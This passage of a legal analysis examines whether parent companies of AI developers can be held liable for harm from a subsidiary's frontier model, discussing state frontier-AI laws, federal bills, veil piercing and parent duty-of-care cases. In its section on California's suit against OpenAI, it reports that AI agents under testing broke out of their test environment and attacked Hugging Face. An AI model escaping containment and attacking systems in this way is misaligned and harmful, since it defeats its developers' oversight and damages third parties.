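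If criminals had directed the attack and used the model only as a tool, the same $2 billion of damage might not be a critical safety incident. The laws cover expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but have no similar category for expert help with hacking.

Suppose Subsidiary published no framework and no report on the model, made one false statement about its catastrophic risks and did not report the incident. If each failure counts as one violation, the maximum penalties are as follows.

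| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| First violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each later violation | $1 million | $3 million |
| Four violations | $4 million | $10 million |
| Share of the $2 billion damage | 0.2 percent | 0.5 percent |

The two states could collect $14 million in total. Subsidiary has $50 million, so it could pay without money from Parent. But the penalties go to the states, and if they collected first, Subsidiary's victims would have $36 million left to share.

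Legislators designed these penalties to punish secrecy and broken promises, not to compensate anyone. Only the attorney general can sue for them in either state, and New York's law expressly creates no right for individuals to sue over violations. Both laws leave other legal claims intact, so victims can still sue for negligence, and the court would have to decide afresh who pays for the rest of the damage. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for the harm, an argument Subsidiary could use to blame Parent.

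The penalties do little to change the incentives described in the previous section. Suppose Subsidiary promised the $20 million of extra testing in its framework and then skipped it. If that counted as a first violation in each state, Subsidiary would owe at most $2 million, and only if someone found out. It could also avoid the violation by promising less. Neither law sets a minimum level of testing, and a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

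Publication may still have some effect, because readers can see when a promise has been removed, and a false statement is easier to prove than carelessness. But for a company with little to lose, the penalties are too small to replace liability for harm. A stricter reading of "per violation" would help only if courts found a very large number of violations. California's penalties would take 2,000 violations to reach $2 billion.

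### The clause in SB 1047

California's legislature had passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and the attorney general could have sued for damages as well as penalties. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill and later wrote SB 53.

The bill required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly and severally liable, meaning that the state could collect the full amount from any of them, if two conditions were met. The affiliates must have taken steps, when developing their corporate structure, to "purposely and unreasonably" limit or avoid liability, and the resulting structure must frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or an injunction. The final bill kept this clause, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

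In the invented group, the condition about recovery is easy to prove because Subsidiary could pay for only a small part of the damage. Motive is harder to prove, because Parent could produce evidence that it chose an offshore company for tax reasons or to hire local researchers. Almost every subsidiary limits its parent's liability on purpose, so a court would have to use the word "unreasonably" to separate ordinary business planning from abuse. It might compare Subsidiary's assets with the harm that Parent could foresee when it set the company up. Parent would do badly on that measure, but it would have a much better defense if it had given Subsidiary $1 billion or bought insurance for it.

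The clause would have covered the bill's own penalties, damages and orders, not private lawsuits. Victims suing for negligence would still have needed another way to hold Parent liable.

SB 1047 also used New York's phrase "group of persons acting in concert" in its definition of a person, but its drafters still wrote a separate clause for affiliated companies. They probably did not expect the definition to make parent companies pay, which is a reason to doubt that the phrase will do so in New York.

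The public fight over SB 1047 was mostly about whether developers should be liable and which models the bill should cover, rather than about parents and subsidiaries. Technology companies strongly opposed the bill, and Newsom thought it overreached by applying strict standards to basic AI functions, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Opponents who rejected the liability itself didn't need to object separately to collecting it from affiliates. But the clause adds its own financial cost, because an investor or parent that can't tell in advance whether a court will find its structure unreasonable may charge more to fund a risky venture, or stay away.

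Supporters of liability respond that a duty to pay damages means little if a developer can choose which company owes them. Newsom accepted part of this reasoning. He wrote in his veto message, quoted in a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable." He wanted more evidence about how AI systems were developing before the state chose its rules.

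Lawmakers then turned away from liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) linked this partly to the controversy over SB 1047, and found that the main state bills that followed, in California, New York and Michigan, focused on transparency. SB 53 has no clause on corporate formalities. This omission matters less than it would have in SB 1047, because a subsidiary with $50 million can afford SB 53's penalties. It would matter a great deal if a state brought back liability for catastrophic harm without the clause.

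### Bills in Congress

Congress has not overridden the state laws, though some of its members have tried. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act that would override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft divided people who wanted federal rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good unless the override were narrowed.

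In July the two representatives introduced the draft's frontier AI provisions as the FRONTIER Act. They wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would also override state laws. By then 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

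Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs called "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. None of the three would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). All three will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January, so their sponsors will probably have to start again.

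The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* treats affiliates much as the states do. It assesses whether a frontier developer is large "together with its affiliates," over the preceding 36 months rather than one calendar year, which makes it harder for a group to fall below the threshold by moving revenue between years. Like the state rule, this test measures size and does not make the parent responsible.

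Under the June draft, a company had to have more than $50 million in gross revenue to be a frontier developer at all, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The state laws use revenue only to separate large developers from the rest, so the treatment of affiliates could have mattered more under the draft. If a federal law applied such a minimum to each company separately, Subsidiary would have no duties, because it has no revenue. Legislators could prevent this by counting affiliates' revenue toward the minimum.

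It is less clear how the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts would divide responsibility within a corporate group. The announcement of the SAFE AI Act covers safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties, but not parent companies or affiliates. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills does not mention affiliates either. This matters especially for the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If "developer" meant only the company that trained the model, the victims in the invented case would have a stronger claim, but the company they could sue would still have only $50 million.

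By contrast, the MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement could make the corporate structure matter less, at least for models released in the United States. If Congress gave the regulator power to set conditions, the regulator could require Parent to guarantee Subsidiary's debts before approving a release, as a bank would before lending to Subsidiary.

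## When courts disregard the separation between parent and subsidiary

Courts occasionally make a shareholder pay its company's debts, a remedy that lawyers call *veil piercing*. In the invented case, Parent would then owe the victims the $1.95 billion that Subsidiary can't pay. But judges reserve veil piercing for abuses of the corporate form, and using a subsidiary to limit losses isn't an abuse by itself. The victims may do better to prove that Parent did some of the harmful work itself, because Parent would then be liable for its own acts and the court wouldn't have to disregard Subsidiary's separateness.

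### The alter ego test in the United States

Each state has its own test for piercing the corporate veil, and California's is typical. The claimant must prove that parent and subsidiary have such a *unity of interest* and ownership that they are no longer really separate, which makes the subsidiary the parent's "alter ego." The claimant must also prove that treating them as separate would produce an inequitable result. California's courts have listed more than a dozen facts that bear on unity of interest, and none is decisive.

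| Fact that favors piercing | The invented group |
|---|---|
| One owner holds all the shares | Yes |
| The companies share staff or equipment | Yes, Parent's staff used Parent's chips |
| The subsidiary has too little capital for the risks of its business | Probably, with $50 million against a $2 billion incident |
| The companies deal with each other on terms that strangers would refuse | Yes, if Subsidiary paid nothing for the staff and chips |
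| Money moves between their accounts without records | Unlikely in a group with competent accountants |
| The subsidiary holds no board meetings and keeps no minutes | Unlikely, because both are cheap to arrange |

Inadequate capital is the hardest of these for Parent to justify. In *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), a girl drowned in a public swimming pool run by a company with no real assets. The California Supreme Court wrote that owners are personally liable if they provide too little capital and take an active part in running the company. Courts compare the capital with the risks the owners could foresee. Parent could foresee an average loss of $60 million from an untested release, more than Subsidiary's total assets.

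The inequitable result is harder to prove. In *Sonora Diamond v. Superior Court* (2000), a California appeals court held that a creditor needs evidence of something like bad faith by the owner, not just difficulty in collecting. Without that requirement, limited liability would disappear whenever a subsidiary went broke, which is when a parent needs it. Courts therefore usually respect ordinary group planning, in which Parent keeps minutes and lends to Subsidiary on written terms, even if Parent admits that it wanted to limit its exposure. The clause in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have been easier to satisfy because it did not require bad faith.

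Florida's test is stricter. As Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida described it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the owner must have dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, and must have used the corporate form fraudulently or for an improper purpose. That misuse must also have caused the claimant's injury. Parent could argue that the AI model, not the corporate structure, injured the victims. The victims would reply that the structure is the reason they can't collect.

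In 1991, the law professor Robert Thompson studied about 1,600 reported American decisions and found that courts had pierced the veil in about 40 percent of them. None of the successful claims reached the shareholders of a publicly traded company. That would reassure Parent's investors but not Parent, which is Subsidiary's only shareholder. Courts pierced in 42 percent of contract cases and 31 percent of cases about accidents and other wrongs, which is odd because lenders can protect themselves better than accident victims can. The percentages cover only disputes that ended in a reported decision, so they don't show how a typical claim would fare.

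Some legislatures have narrowed the test. In Texas, a claimant cannot rely on missing minutes or other neglected formalities, and a creditor suing over a contract must generally prove that the owner committed actual fraud for its own direct benefit. Ohio's Senate Bill 146 is part of a more recent push to narrow piercing by statute, though the state's case law was already demanding. In *Dombroski v. WellPoint* (2008), a patient accused an insurer of refusing in bad faith to pay for treatment and tried to hold the insurer's parent liable. The Ohio Supreme Court refused, holding that the owner must have used its control to commit fraud, an illegal act or a similarly unlawful act.

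Careless testing of an AI model probably wouldn't meet Ohio's test either, unless it also broke a statute. If a subsidiary released a model without the safety documents that California or New York requires, that might count as the illegal act. The frontier AI laws could then matter more to victims than their small penalties suggest, although they would still have to link the missing documents to their losses.

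### The English test, and how an offshore company can bring it into play

American courts often decide piercing claims under the law of the place where the owner formed the subsidiary, though not consistently. Several popular offshore centers, including the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, have legal systems based on English common law, and their judges give English decisions great weight. If Parent forms Subsidiary in one of them, a Californian court might apply a much narrower test.

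The leading English case on corporate groups is *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990). Cape, an English company, mined asbestos in South Africa through its group and sold it in the United States through a subsidiary. Workers at a Texas factory fell ill and won a judgment against Cape in a Texas court, where Cape had not defended itself. When they tried to collect in England, they argued that Cape had been present in the United States through its subsidiaries, partly because the whole group was one economic unit.

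The Court of Appeal accepted that Cape had arranged its American business so that liabilities would fall on other companies in the group, but held that Cape was free to do so. It described the right to use a corporate structure this way as "inherent in our corporate law," whether or not doing so was desirable.

*Prest v Petrodel* (2013) concerned a divorce in which the husband's companies owned several London houses that the wife wanted. In the Supreme Court, Lord Sumption wrote that a judge may pierce the veil only when a person deliberately evades an *existing* legal obligation by putting a company he controls in its way. One of his examples was a former managing director who had promised not to solicit his old employer's customers and formed a company to do it for him. Some of the other judges would not rule out further exceptions. The wife won without the court piercing the veil, because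 it concluded that the companies held the houses on trust for her husband.

The victims in the hypothetical case would lose under this test because Parent owed them nothing when it set up Subsidiary, so there was no existing obligation for it to evade. The outcome would be different if a court had already ordered Parent not to release the model and Parent had then passed the weights to Subsidiary to release.

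English courts can sometimes reach a company's owner by interpreting the statute that creates the duty. In *Hurstwood Properties v Rossendale* (2021), landlords had leased empty buildings to companies with no assets so that those companies would owe the local property tax. The Supreme Court refused to pierce the veil, but it let the councils' claims against the landlords proceed, holding that Parliament could not have meant such a company to count as the building's owner for tax purposes. The same approach would support the argument that Parent "trained" the model under the frontier AI laws.

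### When the parent runs the hazardous operation itself

The US Supreme Court sharply distinguished owning a subsidiary from doing its work in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the ruling behind the pollution study described earlier. From 1965 to 1972, CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, owned the company that owned a contaminated chemical plant in Michigan. Federal law charges the cost of cleaning up a site to anyone who owned or "operated" it when the pollution occurred.

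Justice David Souter, writing for a unanimous court, distinguished two ways CPC could be liable. It would owe its subsidiary's share only if the government could pierce the veil. It would owe a share of its own if it had operated the plant, meaning it had managed or conducted activities specifically related to pollution, such as disposing of waste or deciding how to comply with environmental rules. The trial judge had looked mainly at how closely CPC controlled its subsidiary, but Souter wrote that the judge should have asked how far CPC took part in running the plant.

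A parent can therefore do what owners normally do, such as monitor a subsidiary's performance, approve its budget and set general policies, without becoming an operator. If Parent had done only these things, it would not be responsible for Subsidiary's AI model either.

The same person is often an officer of both parent and subsidiary. Souter presumed that such officers wear their "subsidiary hats" when they work on the subsidiary's business. The presumption weakens as their conduct departs from normal practice, and it is weakest when they do something that helps the parent but is plainly against the subsidiary's interests. It does not cover someone who works only for the parent, as CPC's environmental affairs director did. He had played a conspicuous part in dealing with the plant's toxic risks, so the Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to examine what he did. That court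 eventually decided that his actions did not amount to operating the plant.

The engineers' role in the invented group seems more damaging to Parent's case than this employee's role was to CPC's, because they worked for Parent, held no position at Subsidiary and carried out the training rather than advising on it. By analogy with *Bestfoods*, a court would care most about the work connected to the danger, such as choosing the safety tests and deciding whether the results were good enough for release, and much less about whether Parent ran Subsidiary's payroll.

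Parent could easily improve its position by making its lead engineers officers of Subsidiary, since a court would then presume that they acted for Subsidiary. The release of the weights might still undermine that presumption, because Subsidiary gave up its exclusive access to the model, probably its most valuable asset, and got nothing in return. If the release helped Parent, perhaps by drawing customers to its other products, an officer of both companies who ordered it would struggle to explain what Subsidiary gained.

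*Bestfoods* interprets a clean-up law, so it does not by itself make anyone liable for an AI model. But its reasoning about which company an act should be attributed to rests on general corporate law, and a judge deciding which company "trained" a frontier model would face much the same problem. Victims who sue for negligence rely on a separate doctrine, the parent's own duty of care.

### Claims against sister companies

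Piercing normally makes a company's owner liable for the company's debts, which is little help to victims if the owner has moved its wealth into another subsidiary. Suppose Parent were only a holding company, and a sister company held the chips, the cash and the customer contracts. The victims would want a court to treat the whole group as a *single enterprise* so that they could collect from the sister company.

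*Mortimer v. McCool* (2021) is the leading recent case on whether sister companies can owe each other's debts. A drunk driver seriously injured a woman after drinking at a Pennsylvania restaurant. She won a multimillion-dollar judgment against the company that held the restaurant's liquor license, but that company had almost no other assets. Another company linked to the same family owned the building, so she asked the courts to make it pay. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court accepted that sister companies can sometimes be liable in this way, but it required common ownership, control from above and an abuse of the corporate form that would make it unjust to treat the companies separately. It rejected her claim, partly because the ownership of the two companies did not match closely enough.

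A wholly owned group would easily meet the ownership requirement, so a claim against Parent's imaginary sister company would depend on proving abuse of the corporate form. Shared branding and a joint budget would not be enough, but moving the chips and contracts out of Subsidiary just before a risky release would be much better evidence. The Texas Supreme Court has almost completely ruled out such claims. In *SSP Partners v. Gladstrong* (2008), it held that affiliated companies that cooperate and share names, offices or employees are not liable for each other's debts unless somebody has also abused the corporate form.

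### The claims against Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

*Garcia* is the most informative AI ruling so far on whether liability can extend beyond the company that runs the product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, its founders, Google, and Google's parent, Alphabet.

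Google had close ties to Character but was not its parent. According to Garcia's allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage, the founders had developed a chatbot at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and started Character. Google later supplied Character with computing power in return for a convertible note, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. In August 2024 Character announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google got a license to Character's model and rehired its founders. Garcia alleged that the founders had created Character to get around Google's safety rules, and that the deal left behind "a shell of a company."

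Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May 2025, Judge Conway allowed the claims against Google to proceed on two grounds, neither of which involves piercing the corporate veil.

- **Supplying a component.** The maker of a part can be liable for a defective product if the part was itself defective, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into the product and this made the product defective. Using technology similar to what Google had published would not have been enough. Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without its chips.
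- **Aiding and abetting.** Google had to have actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and give it substantial assistance. The judge found knowledge plausible because Google's own researchers had warned about the dangers of the earlier chatbot. She distinguished an ordinary service open to everyone, such as a Twitter account, from computing that Google had tailored to Character's needs.

The finding on knowledge was more open to challenge. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, pointed out that the judge could not yet consider what Google or Character had done about the problem since 2021. Later evidence might have shown that Google lacked actual knowledge because it believed somebody had fixed the problem. Google's spokesperson said the two companies were "entirely separate," according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

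Alphabet left the case without a ruling on whether a holding company is liable for its subsidiary's conduct. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reported that the judge had dismissed the claims against Alphabet, but according to a footnote in her order, Garcia had asked at an April hearing to drop the company from the case while keeping the right to sue it later.

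The only argument for piercing the corporate veil concerned the founders, who lived outside Florida. Garcia argued that the court's power over the company extended to them because the company was their alter ego. The judge refused for the time being to dismiss them from the case and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence, without deciding whether they met Florida's three conditions.

In January 2026 Garcia settled with Character, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms were undisclosed, and the court filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). In October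 Character filed for bankruptcy and began looking for a buyer, according to the company's account in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). Being able to sue a solvent supplier now matters much more to anyone with an unpaid claim against Character.

Garcia's arguments would suit the victims in the invented case fairly well. Parent supplied the chips, the money and the people, far more than Google allegedly supplied. Its engineers knew what testing they had skipped, but the victims would still have to prove Parent knew that Subsidiary was doing something wrongful, not just that it was taking a risk. They would not need to show abuse of the corporate form. But the ruling only let a case continue, other courts need not follow it, and the case settled before a jury tested the allegations.

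### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Four months earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. It also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice in California that lets a plaintiff add others later.

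Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights the public shares. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. He is seeking court orders to end the practices, surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

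The complaint refers to the Foundation and the Group together as "OpenAI" and attributes the testing decisions to that combined name. The state will probably have to be more specific to win against the Foundation. In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), a California appeals court held that one company is not liable under the Unfair Competition Law merely because of its relationship with another. The defendant must have participated in the unlawful practice and controlled it. Parent would have trouble avoiding liability under that rule because its own staff ran the training.

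The Foundation's position is less clear. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, it held only about a quarter of the Group's shares but kept the power to appoint the Group's directors. That makes the usual alter ego argument harder, since other investors own most of the business. The better argument may rest on what the Foundation did. Conditions that state officials attached to the restructuring let its safety committee stop a model's release. Under *Bestfoods*, holding that power is ordinary oversight, while using it to approve a particular test would look more like running the operation. The state would need evidence of what the committee knew and decided before July.

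Even if the Foundation had no money, an order against it would be useful to the state because the Foundation can replace the Group's directors. Collecting from the Foundation should also be simpler than collecting from Subsidiary. California Attorney General Bonta had already secured a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California, as he announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

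In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. He did not argue that the state had sued the wrong company. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's legal defense was not yet due in early December.

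Other plaintiffs have tried to describe each company's role separately. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) sued on behalf of Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user, against the OpenAI subsidiary that allegedly owns the GPT-4o model, arguing that the owner profits from the technology and is liable for its defects. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued the Foundation, the Group, three other OpenAI companies and chief executive Sam Altman. According to PPC Land's summary, Florida's complaint identifies the Foundation as the publisher of the official rules for how ChatGPT should behave. Because that allegation concerns the Foundation's own conduct, it could survive even if a court treated the companies as separate.

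Four advocacy groups sued several developers in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They named both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, but they sued Google and not its parent Alphabet, and SpaceX's two AI subsidiaries and not SpaceX. They want court orders rather than damages, so a subsidiary's wealth matters less to them.

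## When a parent company owes its own duty of care

A parent company can be liable for its own carelessness to people its subsidiary harms. Such a claim is for negligence, which means breaking a *duty of care*, a legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm particular people. The court doesn't have to pierce the corporate veil, because it treats the parent much as it would treat an outside consultant who took charge of the subsidiary's safety and did the job badly.

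English courts have used cases about asbestos, mines and oil spills to work out when a parent company owes its own duty of care. Several of the best-known rulings decided only whether a case could go to trial in England, so they did not find any parent liable.

### Two asbestos claims

*Chandler v Cape plc* (Court of Appeal, 2012) concerned the same Cape group whose American asbestos victims had failed to collect in *Adams v Cape*. David Chandler loaded bricks for a Cape subsidiary for short periods between 1959 and 1962. The subsidiary also made asbestos board on the site in an open-sided factory, and the dust drifted to where he worked. He developed asbestosis about 50 years later. By then the subsidiary no longer existed and its insurance did not cover the disease, so he sued the parent.

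Cape employed a doctor who researched the link between asbestos dust and lung disease, and a chief chemist whose laboratory developed products for the group. The trial judge found that Cape knew about the escaping dust. Lady Justice Arden, who gave the leading judgment, held that Cape should have told the subsidiary how to protect its workers or made sure that it protected them. She "emphatically" rejected any suggestion that the court was piercing the corporate veil. She gave no weight to the fact that the subsidiary no longer existed, because the duty depended on what Cape knew and did when Chandler worked there.

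Arden held that a parent may owe a duty to its subsidiary's employees in circumstances such as these:

1. The two companies' businesses are the same in a relevant respect.
2. The parent knows more, or should know more, about some relevant aspect of health and safety in the industry.
3. The parent knows, or should know, that the subsidiary's way of working is unsafe.
4. The parent knows, or should foresee, that the subsidiary or its employees will rely on it to use that knowledge to protect them.

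A duty can arise when the four points are met, and it may arise in other situations too. Chandler did not have to prove that Cape completely controlled the subsidiary or ran its on-site safety measures. Evidence that a parent regularly intervenes in the subsidiary's production or funding can be enough for the fourth point, even if the parent does not intervene in safety policy.

In *Thompson v The Renwick Group plc* (2014), the Court of Appeal rejected a claim that a parent company owed a duty of care to a worker at its subsidiaries. David Thompson had unloaded raw asbestos by hand for two haulage companies in Salford in the 1970s. By the time he sued, neither company had assets or suitable insurance, so he claimed against their parent, Renwick. He could show that his new truck came in Renwick's colors, that delivery notes carried its name, and that a manager had come from what he took to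 be Renwick's headquarters to run the depot.

The trial judge thought this was enough for Renwick to owe a duty of care, but the appeal judges disagreed. The manager was a director of the subsidiary and ran it on the subsidiary's behalf, even if Renwick had nominated him. The trucks and paperwork showed only that sister companies worked together. There was no evidence that Renwick did anything except hold shares, so the court had no reason to think Renwick knew more about asbestos than the companies that handled it.

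A holding company at the top of an AI group would want to show that it resembles the parent company in Renwick. Alphabet, for example, could argue that Google has the expertise. A claimant would then need evidence that Alphabet's own staff knew about the danger and did something about it, or led others to think they would.

### Copper in Zambia and oil in Nigeria

In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court considered whether a parent's duty could extend beyond its subsidiary's workforce. About 1,800 Zambian villagers said that a copper mine had polluted the water they used for drinking and farming, and they sued the mine's owner, Konkola Copper Mines, and its English parent, Vedanta. The court held that they had an arguable case against Vedanta. Owning a subsidiary gives a parent the opportunity to intervene in its operations, but a duty depends on whether and how the parent uses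 that opportunity.

A parent company can owe its own duty of care if it takes over management of the dangerous activity, alone or jointly with the subsidiary, or if it advises the subsidiary on a particular risk. It can also owe one if it enforces its policies through training and supervision, or if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries. King & Wood Mallesons' *The sins of the child* lists these routes and notes that there may be others.

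The court rejected Vedanta's argument that a parent could never incur a duty just by issuing group-wide policies. It reasoned that such policies may contain systemic errors that cause harm when a subsidiary follows them. Sheehan (2019) pointed out that a parent may also be liable if its policies are sound but it fails to implement and enforce them. Similarly, a parent that publicly promises to supervise its subsidiaries may be liable if it fails to do so.

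According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing risk in multinationals*, the villagers relied on material in which Vedanta claimed responsibility for environmental standards across its group and for enforcing them through training and monitoring. The court found this evidence strong enough for a trial, but the parties settled in 2021, so no judge decided whether Vedanta had broken a duty.

The Supreme Court took the same approach in *Okpabi v Royal Dutch Shell* (2021), in which two Nigerian communities sued Shell and its Nigerian subsidiary over oil spills. The Court of Appeal had treated mandatory group-wide policies as weak evidence that Shell controlled the pipelines, and had weighed the evidence before Shell disclosed its internal documents. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, and Hausfeld's *Supreme Court allows appeal against Shell and Nigerian subsidiary* describes the court's warning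 against holding a mini-trial at such an early stage.

The court in *Okpabi* warned against a rigid test for when a parent company owes a duty of care. Ordinary negligence principles apply, and a claimant need not prove that the parent had general control of its subsidiary, because a parent can delegate authority and still manage the dangerous work. Shell's internal documents suggested that its business lines advised on decisions before its formal corporate bodies approved them. The ruling was again about jurisdiction, and the court did not find that Shell had caused anyone's losses.

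Two weeks earlier, in January 2021, the Court of Appeal in The Hague had gone further in a case that four Nigerian farmers and the environmental group Milieudefensie brought against Shell over pipeline leaks. Applying Nigerian law, the court held Shell's Nigerian subsidiary liable for damage near two villages, Oruma and Goi. The parent did not have to compensate the farmers, but the court found that it owed a duty of care over leak detection on the Oruma pipeline, where it had involved itself in whether to install a detection system. The court ordered both companies to make sure the pipeline had one.

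The split result shows how narrow a parent's duty can be. Shell's parent company was responsible for the one safety measure it was involved in, but not for every spill. An AI parent company that runs its group's cybersecurity tests might similarly owe a duty over those tests, but not over how the subsidiary handles its users' data.

### BHP and the Mariana dam

On November 5, 2015, the Fundão dam near Mariana in Brazil collapsed, killing 19 people and releasing more than 40 million cubic meters of mining waste, which traveled over 600 kilometers to the sea. The dam belonged to Samarco, a Brazilian company that BHP Brasil and the mining company Vale owned in equal shares. More than 600,000 people, businesses and municipalities sued two companies at the top of the BHP group, one English and one Australian, in London for an estimated £36 billion.

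In *Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Ltd* (2025), the High Court found both companies liable. Mrs Justice O'Farrell applied Brazilian law, as both sides had agreed. Brazil's environmental law makes a "polluter" pay regardless of fault, and the term covers anyone only indirectly responsible for the polluting activity. Brazilian courts consider whether someone controlled, took part in, funded or profited from the activity, or created the risk.

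The judge found that BHP and Vale controlled Samarco and that BHP took part in its business, from strategy to operational details. BHP had also taken responsibility for assessing and managing the dam's risks, according to Serle Court's *Município de Mariana v BHP [2025] EWHC 3001 (TCC)*, a summary from barristers' chambers whose members represented the claimants. BHP had approved and funded projects to increase production and raise the dam. It did not matter that BHP held only half of Samarco and did so through other companies.

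BHP was also liable for its own fault. Its control over Samarco and its role in managing the dam gave it a legal duty to avoid causing harm through carelessness. O'Farrell found that there was "overwhelming evidence" before the collapse that the dam was at risk of liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly flows like a liquid. BHP knew or should have known about the poor drainage, but Samarco kept raising the dam.

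The court rejected one of the claimants' arguments, that BHP had abused its power as a controlling shareholder under Brazilian corporate law. Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* explains that only the subsidiary could sue for breach of those duties. The claimants therefore had to rely on the environmental and negligence rules, which protect people outside the company.

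On May 6, 2026, the Court of Appeal refused BHP permission to appeal. English courts treat foreign law as a question of fact, and appeal judges rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. Lord Justice Fraser wrote that BHP was "a world away" from meeting the standard for overturning them. Clifford Chance's *Where foreign law is fact, is appeal a fiction?* (2026) argues that the losing side in such cases may effectively have no appeal, even when the dispute is almost entirely about law.

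The court has not yet awarded damages. It will hear evidence about the claimants' losses from April to December 2027 and closing arguments in March 2028, according to *Court of Appeal shuts down BHP's attempt to overturn Mariana liability judgment*, an announcement by the claimants' lawyers, Pogust Goodhead. About 200,000 claimants have already received compensation through other schemes, and some may have signed away the rest of their claims. Two litigation funders are also backing rival law firms in a dispute over who represents the victims, according to de Paoli and Trivedi (2026) in *Private Credit Investors Clash Over £36 Billion BHP Dam Collapse Litigation*. In November the Court of Appeal agreed to consider whether a committee of clients can replace Pogust Goodhead as the lawyers for 442,000 claimants, as Parreiras (2026) reported in *Justiça britânica autoriza recurso sobre troca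 de advogados de atingidos*.

O'Farrell applied Brazilian law, so her ruling does not bind English judges applying English law. It is useful to them mostly as an example of the evidence that can prove a parent's involvement. Brick Court Chambers' *From Vedanta to Mariana* (2026) suggests that her findings on control, risk management and participation may guide an English court facing a question like the one in *Vedanta*.

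### How an English parent brings a foreign subsidiary into court

Claimants can sue an English parent company in England by delivering the claim to its registered office. To add a foreign subsidiary, they can ask the court for permission on the basis that it is a "necessary or proper party" to the claim against the parent, which lawyers call the *anchor defendant*. They must have a genuine claim against each company and persuade the court that England is the proper place to try the case against the subsidiary.

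The anchor was especially strong in *Vedanta* because EU law still applied in Britain, and it prevented an English court from turning away a claim against an English company on the ground that another country was more suitable. If the court had sent the claim against the mine's owner to Zambia, judges in two countries could have reached opposite conclusions about the same pollution. Devereux Chambers' *Rob Weir QC in Supreme Court win on jurisdiction* explains that this risk had helped claimants keep their claims against both companies in England.

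The Supreme Court gave the risk of conflicting judgments much less weight because Vedanta had offered to be sued in Zambia, where the villagers could have sued both companies together. The case still stayed in England because the villagers had no realistic way to fund such a large case in Zambia or to find lawyers there with enough experience to run it.

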